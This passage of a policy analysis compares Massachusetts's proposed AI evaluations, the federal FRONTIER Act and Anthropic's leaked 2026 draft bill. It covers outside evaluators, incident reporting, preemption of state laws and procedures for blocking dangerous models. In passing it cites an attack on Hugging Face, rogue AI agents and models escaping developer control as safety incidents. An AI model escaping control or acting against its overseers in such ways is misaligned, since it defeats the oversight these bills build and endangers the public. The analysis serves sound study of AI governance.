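An Illinois auditor could pass a company that had kept every promise in a poor safety plan. A Massachusetts evaluator could report that the same company's model was dangerous, but the state could not use that finding to halt the model's development. The Massachusetts proposal is stronger than SB 53 on verification, but it would add little or nothing to the state's power to stop unsafe conduct before harm occurs. It also does not restore the release ban that was dropped from New York's bill.

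Ryan reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described Anthropic as at odds with other big technology firms over the evaluations. Press accounts of the dispute do not mention Anthropic seeking any amendments.

OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. In August OpenAI wrote to the negotiators asking them to copy Illinois instead, and it later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Drecksler (2026),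 in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*.

OpenAI's request shows an opponent using an existing law as the reasonable limit, as the critics feared. But OpenAI chose Illinois's law, which requires audits, rather than SB 53. In less than a year, industry was citing a stricter law as the limit.

Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave both the results and a company's compliance uncertain. Anthropic had made much the same argument against SB 1047. Its support for the Massachusetts evaluations marks a change in its position on whether outsiders can usefully judge a model's safety, but not on early enforcement, because the evaluators' findings would lead to publicity rather than a penalty or court order.

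The endorsement could still hurt Anthropic, because its own models would face about three outside reviews a year and a bad result would be public. But praising a proposal that may never become law is easier than complying with it, and Anthropic has less to lose than a rival whose models would do worse in the reviews. Even so, the company gave the sponsors unqualified public praise, which it had withheld from SB 1047.

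Demands also rose in Massachusetts, where they were already high. In January 2025, State Senator Barry Finegold filed an AI safety bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). A sponsor told a hearing that it would require annual safety assessments, third-party audits and incident reports to the Attorney General, according to Citizen Portal. The 2026 provisions, which Finegold also sponsored, still went beyond disclosure after SB 53 became law.

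His persistence explains more of the increase than Anthropic's support does. The Hugging Face attack probably helped keep the proposal under consideration, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported growing concern about rogue AI agents after the attack.

The proposal may still fail. The Senate passed it on 24 July 2026 as part of a $575 million economic development package, but the version the House had passed 148–2 on 8 July contained no rules on frontier AI, and neither did Governor Maura Healey's original plan. Negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they still had not reached agreement on 3 December, and that the House's chief negotiator had said legislators might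 not finish all twelve of the bills then in talks. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over.

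## The draft federal bill of 2026 and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic's draft federal bill alarmed its critics more than its support for SB 53 had, because Congress can stop states from going further, while a state law can only set an example for other states. The draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would have overridden state laws that Anthropic had supported, and critics thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

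### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members released on 4 June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant criticism over this idea. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt yet at federal rules for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

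Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the revised bill on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Some advocates of regulation still had reservations, as the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the Commerce Department in charge. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53, would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the rule would almost certainly have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

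Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough. The bill defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes further than Illinois's yearly compliance audit.

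The bill does not clearly require a company to take the evaluator's advice. The company must describe its response within 14 days, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. A company that ignores this process faces fines of up to $1 million a day. The text sets no fine for a company that responds but does too little, though Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action.

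### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, six days after the House discussion draft. The company's position had changed considerably since it endorsed SB 53. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, describes transparency alone as "no longer sufficient". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

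In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power specified in the FRONTIER Act, if the developer also had large AI revenues or research spending. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators, and the government would publish standards for those evaluators and consider licensing them. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

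Anthropic offered a set of options for stopping dangerous models. An agency might fine a developer, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To guard against abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court before taking any of these steps. They could also let it act first in an emergency, with its order lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it.

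Anthropic said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework, and then only on the specific functions Congress chose to take over.

### How the draft would have blocked a model

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill. Anthropic then shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. The accounts by Hashim and Stanciuc describe the following procedure:

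1. An evaluator registers with the Commerce Department. It needs no licence and certifies itself. The developer may pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. The evaluator checks the developer's models and practices. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce petitions a federal court. It has to make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
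4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

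Even so, the draft would have gone well beyond SB 53 by requiring outside evaluation and giving the government a way to stop a model. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act because it might displace that bill.

The table sets the draft beside the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework.

| Issue | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, published in October |
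|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, perhaps licences | Commerce licenses them and can revoke a licence | Certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Several options, with or without going to court first | Commerce Secretary orders it, with immediate effect | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| State laws overridden | None unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework; then only specific functions | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting on catastrophic risks | The same three subjects, plus state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
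| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers to cover; possibly wider rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum standards and reviews them yearly | Commerce may not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |
| Security | Protects the whole development environment, including against insiders | Developers describe how they protect model weights | Stronger than FRONTIER, in Hashim's view |
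| Automated AI research | One of four named risks | Not named, though evaluators cover internal use of models | Has provisions for it |

The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators, blocking and updates. It also fell short of the framework Anthropic said it was translating, particularly on evaluators and on when Congress should override the states.

Hashim praised the draft's advantages over the FRONTIER Act, which were its rules on company security and its handling of containment failure and automated AI research. Containment failure and automated research could both cause trouble before a company releases anything, as the Hugging Face attack had just shown for containment. Hashim still thought the draft's weaknesses outweighed these advantages.

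### Who checks the evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licences or standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about such evaluator shopping in June.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the draft federal bill, developers would hire the evaluators, and the yearly compliance auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. But a FRONTIER evaluator would have more to lose by being lenient. It could get a licence only if Commerce found its methods adequate and its staff independent of the industry. It would lose that licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

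The FRONTIER Act has its own weakness, because it would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, leaving Commerce as the main check on them. If Commerce licensed poor evaluators, victims could rarely sue those evaluators.

Cimino said Anthropic would revise its draft to make clearer that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. The change would help states such as Illinois, which is about to require audits, but would not by itself create the national standards the company had recommended in June.

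### Act first or go to court first

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft directed the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge could presumably consider both, but a list that includes only the harm of blocking gives the developer's lawyers an advantage. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

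The two bills would work very differently in an emergency. If an evaluator reported that a model could soon help someone release a dangerous pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order the developer to withdraw the model, and the order would take effect on delivery. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there was no time. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare a petition and persuade a judge before the developer had to withdraw the model.

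The FRONTIER order could last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days at a time. Courts could not review the first order until the Secretary had issued the final one, except on constitutional claims. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating either order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

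That would be a great deal of power for one political appointee, who could shut down a company's main product for six weeks before ordinary court review. Anthropic had particular reason to worry. Hashim said "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, though he concluded that Anthropic was now putting its own protection first.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said Anthropic would keep discussing the point. He also said the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place.

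Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, unlike most workplace accidents. He pointed out that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first, and the company to be able to challenge the order quickly in court afterward. In his view, the government already worked this way, as it had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. But he thought it did so without a proper procedure and had damaged relations with allies.

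He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. This makes the draft's burden of proof especially heavy, because Commerce would have had to build its own case and the court would not have had to defer to the evaluator, the only outsider who had seen the evidence.

Anthropic's framework already contained a reasonable compromise, an emergency order that lapses unless a court upholds it. The government could stop a model on the first day, but a hostile official would have to convince a judge to keep it offline for long. Mowshowitz's proposal is similar. To match this compromise, the FRONTIER Act would need earlier court review, and Anthropic's draft would need to let Commerce act before court review.

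### What the states would have lost

Both bills would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would leave child safety laws alone. Hashim reads the override as covering the main provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. It does not mention bans on dangerous releases or requirements to build a shutdown switch, so states could apparently still adopt them. It also preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those California's Attorney General later used to sue OpenAI. But the preemption has no expiry date, unlike the three-year override in the June discussion draft.

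Hashim reported that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said states would have kept their common law on liability. A state court could therefore have made a developer pay damages after a disaster, but could not have suspended the model to prevent one. Anthropic had favoured a similar division for SB 1047.

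Cimino defended preemption as a common feature of American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard", and that any override should be narrow. He also argued that some members of Congress were deeply reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation. But he accepted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

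Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have overridden state law. A national disclosure rule may well be worth more than several similar state rules, but the objection is hard to answer because the draft would have taken powers from states without giving the federal government equally useful ones.

Preemption also weakens the argument for accepting a modest law as a first step, because the states could not take the next step themselves and would have to wait for Congress, as with the cigarette labelling law of 1965.

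### A law that could not keep up

Hashim called the draft "remarkably rigid" because it would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI might be fully able to improve itself as soon as 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said a law overriding many state safety laws should at least set up federal regulation that could "evolve in time".

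The rigidity would have mattered more because New York's new AI office can consider further reporting requirements. A federal law that overrode those requirements and gave Commerce no similar power would have made the whole country's rules harder to update.

The FRONTIER Act would be more flexible. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. It would also set minimum requirements for evaluators' assessments. But it could raise, not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, so it could exempt more companies but not add smaller ones. Anthropic had asked for the same one-way rule in SB 1047, and California's legislature had refused.

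Cimino defended the draft generally by saying that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. He added that some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, were too new for the company to know whether or how to turn them into legislation. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the draft's other problems. Newness may excuse leaving some ideas out, but regular updates were not a new idea, since Anthropic had recommended in June a yearly review and possible rulemaking by an agency.

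### California's numbers in a national bill

Cimino said the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law, where SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe. He pointed out that they did not limit companies' liability and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

This is good evidence for the accusation that Anthropic's support for modest laws lowered expectations. A compromise made in Sacramento in 2025 became the starting point for national legislation a year later, and the company could defend it as an existing standard without having to argue that it was right.

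The threshold also matters more in a law that can stop models. In SB 53 it mainly determines which dangers a company must write about and report, while in the draft it would have determined when the government could intervene. With this threshold, if a model was about to cause 40 deaths and $900 million of damage, a company under a disclosure law might not have included the danger in its safety plan, but under a blocking law the government could not use that law to stop the model.

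But the FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds, and its sponsors introduced it in July, before the October leak. Critics who called it the stronger bill were therefore defending the same thresholds. California's SB 53 could influence Congress without Anthropic's draft, and the law's other supporters share responsibility for that influence. Anthropic did add to that influence in June, when its framework recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's.

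Mowshowitz said the thresholds had always been a compromise and that complaints about them were as valid before as they were now. He thought the balance of political power had since changed, partly because the Hugging Face attack gave advocates a real example to cite. A compromise that was sensible in 2025 could therefore be a poor opening offer in October 2026.

### Amodei's account

Amodei gave his own explanation on X on 7 December, in reply to an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. A full Chinese translation of the post appears in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, and that he had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show the company was serious about it. He said he had never meant the text to be a complete proposal for AI safety law.

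He took responsibility for packaging the text to look like a finished bill and for making its preemption provisions too broad. He said he had not read the text because Anthropic was not seriously pushing to get it passed. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with lawmakers in Washington.

This makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately planned to weaken federal law. It does not answer Mowshowitz's point that circulating a bill shows Congress what you want. Congressional staff could not have known that Amodei had not read it. Circulating an unpublished bill was ordinary practice. Semafor reported in September that AI labs and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on another one.

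Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what it set out in its published frameworks and essays. The draft is hard to reconcile with this claim, even apart from the preemption language he regretted, because it omits the evaluator standards the framework had recommended.

In a fuller defence of going to court, he argued that an agency that can block models as it pleases may never develop a careful procedure and may end up approving too much, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter. This is plausible, though he gave no examples, and it applies better to an unlimited power than to the FRONTIER Act, because the bill would require Commerce to give written reasons for a final order and would let a court review it. An agency that has to win in court before it can block a model may also decide not to try.

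The post also made new claims about the California bills. Amodei said he had phoned Newsom in 2024 to repeat Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047. He also said that before SB 53, Anthropic had produced a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. According to Amodei, the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. If so, Anthropic did not want all of the compromises that later shaped the national debate. Amodei did not name the other company or say what the stronger draft contained.

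### Whether the backlash made Anthropic's position stronger

Cimino promised in October to update the draft's preemption language, but Anthropic has not published a revised text. In December, Amodei was not sure whether Anthropic would write legislative language again. It might instead offer an informal framework for members of Congress to use in their own bills.

The company has, however, changed what it asks for. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listed five:

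- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators with access like that of employees
- a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves
- pacing the development of frontier models

In his X post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five. He said the last would use the power to block unsafe models to control the pace of development, and he described the speed limit as a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of that limit internally.

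Six weeks after the leak, Amodei also said that federal law should mainly be a floor, which states may exceed, rather than a ceiling. This is the change that the backlash can most plausibly explain. Anthropic's June framework had accepted federal ceilings on some subjects if the national law was strong enough, and Cimino was still defending preemption in October. The word "mainly" leaves room for some preemption.

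The backlash explains much less of the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already called in September for slower improvements in AI capabilities, and Cimino said Anthropic was working on turning those ideas into policy. The Hugging Face attack and the summer's other incidents had also made stricter rules easier to propose. On this reading, Anthropic was moving towards stronger terms before the leak, and the draft was already out of date when Politico published it.

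Some safety researchers still find the new terms too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. He was writing for the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

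Congress may soon test the principles. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses.
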